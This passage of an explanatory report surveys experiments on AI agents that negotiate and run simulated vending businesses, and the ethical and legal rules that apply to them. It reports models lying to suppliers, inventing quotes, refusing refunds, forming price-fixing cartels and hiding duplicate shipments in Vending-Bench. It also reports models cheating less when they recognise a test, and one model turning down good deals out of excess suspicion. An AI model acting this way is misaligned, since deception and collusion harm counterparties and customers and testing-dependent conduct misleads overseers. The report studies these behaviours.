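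The leading models came close to the best total outcome the market allowed, but only when search worked ideally, and their performance dropped sharply as the market grew. A customer and a restaurant can therefore lose a good deal before any bargaining starts, because the customer's agent never finds the restaurant that would suit the customer best. A test with one buyer and one seller can't measure this failure, because it starts with the two already matched.

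Every model was also severely biased toward the first proposal it received, so responding quickly gave businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over offering something better. As a rough illustration, if a customer's agent is ten times as likely to take the first of two offers as the second, the first gets 91 percent of the sales, and if it is thirty times as likely, the first gets 97 percent.

This bias towards the first offer weakens a buyer more than politeness does, because it gives up the buyer's main protection against a high price, which is the option of going to another seller. Businesses that discovered the bias would have more reason to reply faster than to charge less. Even if every negotiation were quick and friendly and ended in a deal, customers could still be buying from the wrong sellers.

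Microsoft also ran tests with dishonest businesses and reported systematic vulnerabilities across the models. A business can win customers with invented reviews without bargaining well or offering a good deal, so a score based on sales or profit in such a market could reflect exploitation rather than skill.

### The price of delay

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compares AI agents' behavior with what game theory recommends. In the simulation, a supplier makes goods for $30 each and sells them to a buyer, who resells them for $60 each. The buyer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40, while the supplier considers both equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and have ten rounds to agree.

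A buyer who expects high demand has a reason to pretend otherwise, because the supplier would charge more if it knew. In the theoretical benchmark, each side does the best it can given its beliefs, and updates those beliefs when it sees the other's offers. Such parties would settle in the first or second round, after 1.25 rounds on average.

The experiment covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba and 9,840 negotiations. The main results come from the 2,160 negotiations in which each model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time and realized 95.4 percent of the available surplus. Most of the shortfall came from contracts with poorly chosen terms, and only about a quarter came from failed deals.

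The agents took an average of 2.98 rounds. When Liang and Xu penalized delay, efficiency fell to 66.2 percent, compared with 96.4 percent for the benchmark.

How bad this is depends on how quickly a deal loses value with delay. In one setting, both sides were patient, and each extra round reduced a deal's value to them by 10 percent. The agents' efficiency there was 74.7 percent, against 97.5 percent for the benchmark. In the other three settings, one side was less patient, and in the most extreme case it valued a third-round deal at only 16 percent of an immediate one.

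Liang and Xu call these figures a stress test. A round between two AI agents takes seconds, so a firm doesn't lose a third of the contract's value just because its agents need three rounds. Delay would matter more if a manager had to approve each offer or if a supplier's goods were spoiling.

The best models bargained for longer than the weakest. Each company's leading model took 3.25 rounds on average and realized 98.9 percent of the surplus, before deducting any charge for delay. The older, weaker models took 2.75 rounds and realized 91.0 percent. The better models seem to have used the extra rounds partly to find better terms and partly to hold out. GPT-5.2 bargained for longer when selling to GPT-5-mini than GPT-5-mini did when selling to GPT-5.2, and it made $931 per sale compared with GPT-5-mini's $680. All of these negotiations ended in a deal.

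Liang and Xu found that the better model didn't always get the larger share when the two sides came from different companies. They say this qualifies the results of Project Deal, which compared only Anthropic's models. In their contests between leading models, Google's Gemini-3-Pro took 66.7 percent of the surplus as a buyer and 47.9 percent as a seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max created nearly as much value as the others when it bargained with itself, but kept only 27.3 percent of the surplus when it sold to them.

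Gemini won its share with extreme opening demands, claiming between 82 and 92 percent of the surplus in its first offer. In this setting, hard bargaining changed how the leading models split the surplus, but all 1,440 negotiations between them still ended in agreement.

The agents' split of the surplus depended even more on how patient the researchers told them to be. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got about 71 percent when only the buyer was patient and about 40 percent when only the seller was. Theory predicts roughly 91 and 13 percent for rational parties, so all the models settled closer to an even split than theory predicts.

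A firm could exploit this by telling its agent to act more patient than the firm is, but a real counterparty would first have to believe that the agent could wait. In the experiment, each agent knew how patient the other was.

### Does toughness pay?

Warm agents did well in the tournament, and dominant ones gained only in the chair sale. Aggressive instructions made no significant difference in Project Deal, and ruthless agents did only slightly better than considerate ones in Project Swap. Gemini, by contrast, made extreme opening offers and got a large share without losing any deals. *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people and language models with purpose-built agents that used Bayesian statistics, a method for updating estimates as evidence comes in. The Bayesian agents obtained the most surplus, even though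 others frequently rejected their aggressive proposals.

Some of the disagreement arises because the experiments varied different things. The tournament measured coldness and toughness separately, and an agent can be cold without being tough. Ruthlessness in Project Swap meant disregarding whether other people got a book they liked. Gemini's toughness was in its opening offer, which a model can phrase pleasantly. None of these experiments shows that an agent would fail if it opened with an extreme demand, thanked the other side for considering it and conceded slowly.

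#### What a failed deal costs

Hard bargaining should work better when an agent loses little from a failed deal. In the tournament's rental negotiation, a completed contract gave each agent about 2,720 points on average, compared with 500 for a breakdown. If a tougher style reduced the deal rate from 63 to 58 percent, the agent would need about 7 percent more points from each completed contract to break even. If a good alternative made a breakdown worth 2,000 points, an increase of a little over 2 percent would be enough.

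This may help explain why frequent rejection didn't ruin the Bayesian agents' results. If they could recover from a rejection by making another proposal, each rejection would have done less harm than a final breakdown in negotiations.

Jared Curhan, one of the tournament's researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other treats it coldly. In Liang and Xu's simulation, both sides got nothing if they failed to agree, which may be why agents put up with Gemini's opening demands. A supplier with one large customer is in a similar position, and an agent that did well by being harsh with such a supplier might lose deals with suppliers that have other customers.

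Tough bargaining may have shown no benefit in Project Deal because the agents only partly followed their instructions or because the sample was small. Losses from failed negotiations are a less likely explanation, since sellers could turn down a low offer and wait for another buyer, and so should have risked fairly little by being tough.

#### Meeting again

Vaccaro and her co-authors compare their result with the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the 1980s, in which computer programs played the prisoner's dilemma against each other many times. "Nice" programs, which never betrayed the other player first, did best because players met again and could return a favor or punish a betrayal.

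The comparison is loose because the MIT agents didn't carry relationships from one negotiation to the next, so warmth could not earn them a reputation. It could help only within a single conversation, by keeping the other agent talking until they reached a deal. Warm agents asked more questions, expressed more gratitude and used more positive language, and all three were associated with agreement.

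None of the other experiments tested long business relationships between agents, so repeated dealing can't explain the differences between their results either, though it might change those results. A supplier that remembered Gemini's extreme first offer could open just as extremely the next time, and the two might then start to lose deals. Warmth could also become less valuable if counterparties learned that a friendly agent gives in.

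#### One price or several terms

Dominance raised an agent's own result in the tournament's chair sale but had no clear effect in the table sale, though both were about price alone. It also had no clear overall effect in the two contracts with several terms. These results only partly fit the expectation that warmth would help more and dominance less in such contracts, which leave room for joint gains that a single price doesn't.

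Among completed contracts, warmth had no significant effect on joint gain, so warm agents' better results in the contracts did not come from finding cleverer trades. Dominance reduced joint gain very slightly. In the rental negotiation, a 50-point increase in dominance lowered the two sides' combined score by 17 points out of almost 5,500.

Agents can bargain hard even when a deal has several terms. In Liang and Xu's simulation, the two sides can first choose the quantity that makes the most money and then bargain over the payment. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro realized 98.7 percent of the surplus when they negotiated, even though Gemini pressed for the larger share.

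#### What the score counts

The choice of score explains more of the tournament's pattern than any of these. Warmth raised an agent's own result in all four tasks when every negotiation was counted, but lowered it in three of them when only completed deals were counted. On that second score, dominance raised the result in two tasks. A company could therefore give developers opposite advice about improving their agents, depending on which score it published from the same conversations.

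Project Deal's price estimates covered only items that sold, which should favor hard bargainers because failed deals don't count against them. Aggressive agents still didn't get significantly better prices, so the score doesn't fully explain their results.

### How well the results have aged

The tournament ran in February 2025 on GPT-4o-mini, which was inexpensive even then. Liang and Xu later tested the same model bargaining with itself, and it accepted contracts that lost money for at least one side 36.2 percent of the time. None of the three leading models did this. The sharpest divide was between models that work through a problem before answering and the two that don't, one of which was GPT-4o-mini. The budget and cost errors that Zhu and colleagues found are therefore probably a poor guide to leading models now, but they may still apply to small, cheap models, including those that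 run on a phone.

The advantage of warmth may also have shrunk. GPT-4o-mini was among the models that closed the fewest deals as a seller in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, and between a quarter and three eighths of the tournament's negotiations ended without agreement. An agent that could keep such a counterparty negotiating had a lot to gain. If nearly every negotiation ends in a deal, as happened with Liang and Xu's leading models, friendliness can add few deals, and agents differ mainly in how much of the surplus they take. Better models could therefore make hard bargaining more profitable.

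That conclusion is tentative, because the two experiments differed in more than their models. Liang and Xu gave the agents the formulas for each side's profit, which makes a worthwhile deal easier to find. Negotiations still break down in other settings. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained on its own share of the surplus missed a quarter of the worthwhile deals when it faced GPT-5.4, a newer model than any in Liang and Xu's experiment.

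Studies have more consistently found a gap between strong and weak agents. It appeared among the nine models in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, between Opus and Haiku in Project Deal, and between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. The gap can change in size or even reverse when the models come from different companies, as Qwen3-Max's poor results as a seller show.

The preference for the first offer is harder to judge. Every model Microsoft tested in 2025 showed it, including the leading ones, so greater ability alone had not removed it by then. A developer might reduce it simply by having the agent collect several offers before choosing, which would also restore the buyer's option of going elsewhere.

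Researchers could test the effect of warmth by running the tournament's instructions on a current model. Vaccaro and her co-authors have committed to publishing the instructions and the transcripts. If the warm agents' advantage disappeared once most negotiations ended in a deal, the original result would largely reflect how often GPT-4o-mini agents failed to reach one.

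## Business simulations scored on profit

Agents in the tournaments only negotiated. An agent that runs a business also decides what to stock, what to charge and whether to refund an angry customer. Some tests score all of this by the agent's final bank balance. The main example is Vending-Bench, from Andon Labs, the San Francisco startup that restocked the shelves in Anthropic's Project Vend.

### How Vending-Bench works

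Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an AI agent $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, emails them to agree on prices, moves the goods from a storeroom into the machine and sets the retail prices. Sales vary with price, weather, season and day of the week. The site costs $2 a day, and the simulation ends early if the agent can't pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

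Some of the suppliers quote unreasonable prices or offer one deal and then substitute a worse one. Even the honest ones try to get as much as they can from the agent. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. Andon Labs based these problems on its experience with real vending machines. By August 2025 it had seven machines, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

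Under its explicit instructions, the agent should maximize its profits, and only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. A supplier's losses and a customer's complaints therefore affect the score only if they change that balance.

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and send money, but each gets its own score. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that in a July 2026 contest the agents knew their rivals were AI systems but not which models they were, because each used a human pseudonym.

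The final balance is a poor measure of bargaining skill because other abilities also affect it. Andon Labs found that the best models work steadily all year and buy at good prices, "whether through persistent negotiation or by finding better suppliers".

### What the models did for the money

In Project Vend, Claude lost money partly because employees could talk it into bad deals. By February 2026 a newer version, Claude Opus 4.6, was instead misleading others in the simulation. It told a supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone. The supplier cut its prices by 40 percent, although the model had also bought from competitors, according to Claude World, a site about Anthropic's models. In its review of the year, the model listed not paying refunds among its winning strategies.

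Futurism reports that in the Arena, Opus 4.6 also deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers and months later denied it. When rivals badly needed stock, it sold them chocolate bars at a large markup.

Two later Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, behaved similarly. In May 2026 Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* described a pattern across all three models that included lying about refunds and using control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 dropped most of this behavior. It still fixed prices with rivals, though less often, and it made less money than Opus 4.7.

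The improvement didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in June, Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing distributor's lower quote. The model also planned to turn a rival into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". A seller in that position could raise the rival's costs at will because the rival would have no other supplier. Claude Opus 5 also invented quotes in Andon Labs' July test. It paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

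The most detailed record is Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). Models often misremember prices, so the company counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. All three models lied to suppliers by this standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a new supplier that it currently paid $1.00, a price it had asked its current supplier for and failed to get. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price.

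The lie saved 35 cents a can, or $350 over 1,000 cans, and this money would count toward the agent's benchmark score like any other. A real wholesaler might ask to see an invoice first, so the simulation may make this sort of lie look more profitable than it is. In another run, Opus 5.5 took the prices it had actually paid, reduced each by about a fifth, and claimed that its previous distributor had charged those amounts.

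OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's AI company, lied to rivals and suppliers, refused most refunds and wrote a rule in its notes to hide duplicate shipments.

The table lists each model's average balance in the solo test, as of late September 2026, and what the model did in that test or in the Arena.

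| Model | Average balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes; proposed or joined a cartel in all six Arena games |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deceptive and power-seeking tactics |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds; rejected collusion |
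| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers; organized a cartel |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Cited competing prices that were real |

The most profitable model never lied, so deception isn't necessary for a high score. It is harder to say whether deception helps, because these models differ in much more than honesty. Opus 4.8 was more honest than its predecessor and earned less, but it may have earned less for other reasons. A fairer test would run one model twice, once with a rule against lying, and compare the balances.

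### A selling point and a warning

A company can advertise its model's profit without mentioning how the model earned it. GPT-6 Sol looks like good value because it reaches 93 percent of Astra's score and costs $104 in fees per simulated year, compared with $810 for Astra. Andon Labs makes this comparison in the same post where it reports that Sol is the first GPT model it has seen lie to suppliers.

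Opus 5 received similarly mixed reviews in July, when it led the solo ranking. Anthropic had just announced that it had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among the company's recent models, and TechFeed notes that reports of its cartels appeared five days later. The announcement and the reports could both be accurate, because a model may rarely deceive people across a broad set of tests but do so often when it runs a business alone.

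Some coverage made the misconduct look more successful than it was. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes the contest between three models and gives Opus 5 the highest balance, $11,182, but that figure is Opus 5's average from the solo test. In the contest, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400 and Opus 5 came second with about $7,000.

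Companies have used Vending-Bench in their marketing, but it isn't among the scores they feature most. LLM Stats' results page, *Vending-Bench 2*, lists one Anthropic model and two Google models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces the launch of the model with the highest Vending-Bench score, but it opens with results in mathematics, coding and computer use.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, drew attention to the Arena in April 2026, after GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7. According to Blockchain News, the appeal was that cleaner tactics had beaten deceptive ones. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that published tests will improve how agents bargain, because a rival's bad conduct gave OpenAI something to boast about. OpenAI could do so only because Andon Labs had read the transcripts and published its findings, since the balance alone would not have shown that GPT-5.5 won honestly. The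 incentive of good publicity did not prevent GPT-6 Sol from lying five months later.

### When sellers cooperate against buyers

At the start of the July contest, all three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as the others agreed.

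Suppose 90 customers a day buy from whichever machine is cheapest and divide evenly when prices are equal. If all three agents keep the agreement, each sells 30 bottles at a 65-cent profit and makes $19.50. If Sol charges a cent less, it sells all 90 and makes $57.60, while the others make nothing. The others will then cut their prices too. If the price falls to $1.60, each agent makes only $3.

The sellers face a prisoner's dilemma in which keeping the agreement is the cooperative choice. But their cooperation raises what customers pay for 90 drinks a day from $144, at $1.60 each, to $193.50, at $2.15 each. Some customers would also stop buying at the higher price, and the surplus from those sales would be lost.

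TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across its games, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. This should count against Opus 5 in a test of trustworthiness, but shoppers probably benefited whenever it started another price war. The cartel that Opus 4.6 organized in February worked better for sellers. Futurism reports that the cartel raised the price of bottled water to $3.

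Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studied the same problem in a simpler market in its August 2026 paper on groups of agents. Three to eight Claude agents sold the same product, which cost each of them 10, and each tried to maximize its own profit. Economists call this a Bertrand game. If the agents play only once and customers buy from the cheapest seller, competition should push the price down to about 10, even with only two sellers.

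Anthropic gave the agents a private channel in some of the experiments, and they used it to collude. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny using a public board that listed their offers.

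Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because sellers with equal costs should also charge the same price under fierce competition. That competitive price would be close to 10, so identical prices of 15 would be a better sign of collusion. Anthropic calls the behavior collusion, but its account doesn't give the prices the agents charged.

Repeated dealing can make both honest bargaining and collusion profitable. If n sellers split the profits from a high price equally, a seller that undercuts the rest takes nearly all of one round's profit and then earns nothing, because the others respond by cutting their prices to cost. Keeping to the high price is more profitable if the chance of another round is at least 1 − 1/n. That threshold is 67 percent with three sellers and 87.5 percent with eight, so in theory larger groups find it harder to keep prices high.

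Anthropic offers a different explanation, that agents running on the same model and facing the same situation tend to make the same choice, so ordinary competition between them can disappear. This tendency hurt the agents in another of the company's experiments, a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to one another. They all settled on the same strategy, betrayed one another at the same moment and lowered everyone's reward.

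Anthropic expects markets with agents from several companies to be more varied, and Sol's price floor didn't last long, which fits this view. But agents from different companies can still collude. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 recruited Google's Gemini 3 Pro to its cartel, along with another Claude model.

This complicates scoring agents on how well they cooperate. Conflict researchers would like AI systems to reach agreements with rivals and keep them when the alternative is a destructive fight. In a pricing game, the same behavior takes money from customers, who have no part in the negotiation. If testers counted only the sellers' joint profit, the most effective cartel would score highest, so they also have to count the customers' gains and losses.

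The September contest suggests that a model can learn to avoid collusion without losing much. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5.5 considered price agreements about thirty times and rejected them all, and neither of its rivals colluded. The three agents made money without a cartel, ending with $10,530, $8,094 and $7,930 on average, or about $26,600 in total. The July contestants, with their price floors and broken truces, finished with a total of about $17,600. Different models played in the two contests, so the gap doesn't prove that honest competition is more profitable.

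### Scoring ethics separately

A tester can also score conduct as well as profit. Anthropic did this in a study of 12 simulated consulting and software tasks, each of which could set business targets against ethical goals. The researchers compared single agents with "AI organizations", in which several agents divide the work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026) reported the results in November.

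In a lending task called "Loan Profit", an agent could earn more by charging higher rates to borrowers with weaker credit. The researchers connected this to the mortgage company Countrywide Financial's $335 million settlement of discriminatory lending allegations. On scales from 0 to 1, a single Claude Opus 4.1 agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while an organization of Opus 4.1 agents scored 0.8 and 0.35.

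The organization earned eight times as much profit as the single agent but scored lower on ethics, a difference that a profit score alone would miss. But the single agent's perfect ethics score is hard to interpret, because a lender that makes hardly any loans has few chances to treat borrowers unfairly. The agent may have been incompetent rather than principled. Comparing organizations and single agents that earned similar amounts would show more clearly whether dividing the work makes conduct worse.

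The study does suggest how this could happen. Agents with narrow duties, such as making financial projections, sometimes lost sight of the task's ethical goals, and some continued without acting on a colleague's objections. A firm might likewise assign one agent to get a low price from a supplier and leave questions of fairness to another. The bargaining agent could then press the supplier hard without considering whether its principal would approve.

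Newer models may have less of this problem. Opus 4.5 showed smaller ethics gaps than Opus 4.1 in the consulting tasks done by email, and both models are now old. The results also varied with how the researchers organized the agents, so a company could reduce the problem without waiting for a better model.

### Do the models know it's a game?

Vending-Bench may make models look more ruthless than they would be in a real business, because they may recognize that no real person loses money and they are told to care only about the bank balance. Similarly, bankrupting friends at Monopoly does not show that a person would do it with real money. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the models in the July contest recognized that they were in a simulation. One of Andon Labs' founders replied that the comparison with people playing games is imperfect, because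 it is less clear that models can reliably tell a simulation from reality.

The instruction can't fully explain the behavior, because models with the same goal acted very differently. GPT-6 Astra never lied, while Grok 4.7 wrote concealment into its notes. Opus 5 recognized at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but later proposed price floors anyway, TechRepublic reports. Still, most business owners who ask for maximum profit also expect their staff to obey the law, and an agent might behave better if its instructions included that requirement. Rerunning the benchmark with one added sentence requiring honest dealing would show how much the wording matters.

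Recognizing a test can also make a model more cautious. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench and remembered details from its paper, including that every product has a set price sensitivity and a base level of sales. A Chinese article, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reports that the model mistook a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for a test question. It placed only small orders, missed out on bulk prices, haggled weakly and finished 12th. Its suspicions were partly correct, since Andon Labs does put dishonest suppliers in the simulation.

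A separate experiment supports the idea that awareness of being tested can improve a model's conduct. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57 percent of the time without it and 53 percent with it. The task had nothing to do with running a business, and peralice calls the work tentative. If the result carries over, Fable 5.2's good behavior in the simulation would be weak evidence that it treats real suppliers honestly.

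Awareness of being tested is becoming more common. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internals during its behavioral audits and found that in 43 percent of them the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell from a transcript whether the model would lie more or less when it doesn't think it is being tested.

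Andon Labs has begun to replace simulation with real commerce. Its *Make Me a Million-Bench* introduces a test in which AI systems think of their own businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. As of early December 2026, one business, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177, and another, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two sales and lost $503. There are too few customers yet to tell whether models deal more honestly when the money is real.

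## Loyalty to the user and duties to the other side

Andon Labs reports a model's lies to suppliers as well as its profit. Whether a developer should train its model not to tell such lies depends on what the developer thinks a bargaining agent owes the other side. The keyboard seller's agent could try to get closer to $70 by keeping quiet about the $40 reservation price, opening with a high asking price, claiming that the seller can't go below $60, or inventing a rival buyer. Most people would accept the first two tactics and object to the invented buyer, but they disagree about the false limit. Whichever tactics a developer rules out, it needs a test that detects when its model uses them.

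An agent can also be too kind to the other side. 凤凰网 reports that in Project Swap, some of the more cooperative agents accepted books their principals had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. The researchers had told these agents to consider the other participants. A paying customer who had given no such instruction might reasonably object if an agent did the same.

### What Anthropic asked the law firms

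Lawyers regularly face this problem, and in October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how they handle it. According to Colliander, two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Anthropic wants to understand how lawyers press a client's case while accepting that the outcome should be reasonable. 凤凰网 describes the aim as a set of norms for models that negotiate with one another.

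Anthropic declined to comment, and the two summaries differ on what each of the newspaper's unnamed sources said. Colliander attributes all the specific ideas to one person close to the company, while 凤凰网 attributes them to two. The report is therefore better evidence of the questions Anthropic is considering than of its decisions.

The user could sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander compares this to a power of attorney. In such a document, Matt Robb could have authorized Muse to sell his keyboard for no less than a certain price and forbidden it to give out his address. A user could also ask the agent to be considerate, even if that meant a worse deal.

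The other side may want proof of such permission. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, proposes that organizations check who runs an agent and what its user has allowed before acting on its requests. The permission would state what the agent may do, how much it may spend and when the permission expires. The organization would then send a receipt so that the user could see and challenge what the agent did. Loosemore, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, wrote the note for public services and established businesses.

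This works well for booking an appointment or paying a fixed bill. But in a negotiation, a spending limit that the seller can read reveals the buyer's reservation price. Even a system that answers only yes or no would reveal it if the seller could keep asking. A seller could find any whole-dollar limit up to $1,000 in ten questions by starting with "Does the permission cover $500?" and halving the remaining range each time. It would be safer to allow a single check, after the two sides have agreed on a price.

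Anthropic is also considering how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation. An agent that asks before every offer saves the user little effort, but one that never asks can do a lot of damage. Suppose an interruption takes a dollar's worth of the user's time, and the agent's judgment is wrong one time in ten. If a mistake costs $5, asking saves only 50 cents on average and isn't worth it. If a mistake costs $50, asking saves $5 on average and is worth it. Irreversible steps, such as giving a stranger an address, justify an interruption even when little money is involved.

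Checking in with the user can also help an agent bargain. A buyer's agent that needs the user's approval to pay more than $60 can truthfully tell the seller this, much as a car salesperson goes off to ask the manager. The seller may then accept $60 to avoid the delay.

The third question is how suspicious an agent should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid", as one of the Financial Times' sources put it. Suppose 2 in every 100 counterparties are dishonest and would cost the user $100 each, while a deal with an honest one is worth $15. A cautious agent avoids 90 percent of the dishonest ones but also turns away 10 percent of the honest ones. Over 100 counterparties, it saves the user $180 and gives up $147 in good deals. If only 1 in 100 is dishonest, it saves $90 and gives up about $149, so the user would be better off with a more trusting agent.

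A security test that includes only attackers would miss the money lost by refusing good deals, and would give the highest score to an agent that trusts nobody. Excessive suspicion also cost Claude Fable 5.2 money in Vending-Bench. A company that wants a sensibly wary agent therefore has to test it with honest counterparties too, and count the good deals it refuses.

### Written rules for Claude and ChatGPT

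Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) sets out the values and conduct the company wants from its models. It uses a negotiation to explain how Claude should treat people it doesn't represent. Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" but not represent their interests. It should be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return, but it doesn't have to follow their instructions and can treat them with suspicion if they show ill intent.

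Anthropic wants Claude to meet a "substantially higher" standard of honesty than many people set for themselves. Claude shouldn't tell even white lies, such as saying it loves a disappointing gift. The blogger thezvi quotes this passage in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* and agrees that "you have to go all the way here".

Under this standard, Claude could refuse to reveal that the keyboard seller would accept $40, but it couldn't say that the seller won't go below $60. American lawyers have more freedom in negotiations. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid a lawyer to make a false statement of material fact to a third person, but under the official commentary, estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about what settlement it would accept ordinarily don't count as material facts. A lawyer could therefore generally make the $60 claim without breaking the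 rule. If Anthropic adopted lawyers' customs wholesale, it would relax its own rule.

To keep a seller's reservation price (the lowest price they would accept) secret without lying, Claude has to decline every question about it, even when a truthful answer would help the seller. Suppose a buyer asks whether the seller would take $50. If Claude answers truthfully whenever the answer is no and declines to answer whenever it is yes, buyers will soon learn that a refusal means yes. A reservation price is sensitive information, and Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* lists balancing honesty with the protection of such information among the difficult tradeoffs that the document should help Claude with.

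OpenAI's rules for its models are less clear about the other side of a negotiation. The October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec* (2025) mentions third parties in its discussion of risks, as people who might mislead the model, for instance by hiding malicious instructions in a website. Its rule against lying concerns the user, whom the assistant shouldn't mislead by default, and a supplier on the other side of a deal isn't the user. The rules against helping with harmful or illegal acts would presumably still cover fraud, but it is harder to say whether they cover a false "final offer".

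OpenAI also distinguishes rules that nobody outside the company can change from defaults that users or developers can override. If honesty toward counterparties is only a default, a firm that uses the model could turn it off, and a test under standard settings wouldn't show how that firm's agent bargains.

OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a public framework and writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can understand and help shape. Publishing such rules lets outsiders check a model against its developer's own standard, and results from Vending-Bench show why they should. Anthropic's published rule on honesty toward the other side of a negotiation is stricter than OpenAI's, but Claude Opus 5.5 was lying to suppliers in Vending-Bench eight months after Anthropic's constitution came out.

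### Certifying an agent

Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers, in their account of Project Swap, also compare AI agents with people who act for others in financial markets. An American stockbroker must seek the best available price for a client, and brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need a similar certificate, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client.

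Most bargaining evaluations tell the model what its principal wants, so the test of understanding would measure something they don't. Someone would also have to choose a pass mark. The agents in Project Swap did only somewhat better than guessing. That may have been good enough for a free book, but few people would let an agent with that record choose between a higher salary and more vacation.

Brokers' duty to seek the best price is harder to apply to AI agents. Stock exchanges publish prices, so an investigator can compare what a broker's client paid with what was available at that moment. Nobody publishes the price of a particular used keyboard, but a certifier could get around this by using simulated buyers.

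A license also suits people better than software. A broker who passes an exam will probably behave much the same next month, but a developer can replace a model overnight, and the same model can behave differently with new instructions. In Vending-Bench, one Claude model's improvement in honesty didn't carry over to the next model. A certificate would therefore have to name the model version and its instructions, and lapse when either changed.

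The best-price rule protects the client. The code of ethics of the National Association of Realtors, which represents American real-estate agents, comes closer to what Anthropic wants from Claude. It makes the client's interests primary but requires members to treat all parties honestly. A certifier following this model could require an agent to pass an honesty test before its prices counted, so that a better deal couldn't make up for a lie.

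### Legal reasons to test

Older law already covers much of what AI models do when they transact for people, although Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that the policy and legal frameworks for such models "simply don't exist yet". Little law has been written specifically for them.

#### Agency and fraud

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person and owes them loyalty. Software generally doesn't qualify. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. Nearly every US state has adopted a statute under which two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The buyer whose agent agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone might therefore owe the money.

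The user may also be liable for the agent's lies. In 1952 the highest court in Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord who had obtained a higher rent by inventing an offer from someone else. If the keyboard seller's agent invents a rival buyer, the seller could face a similar claim even if they hadn't asked for the lie. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares.

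When several companies have contributed to an agent, it is less clear which should pay. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* raises the question of whether responsibility lies with the organization that deployed the agent, the company that supplied the AI or the person who wrote its instructions.

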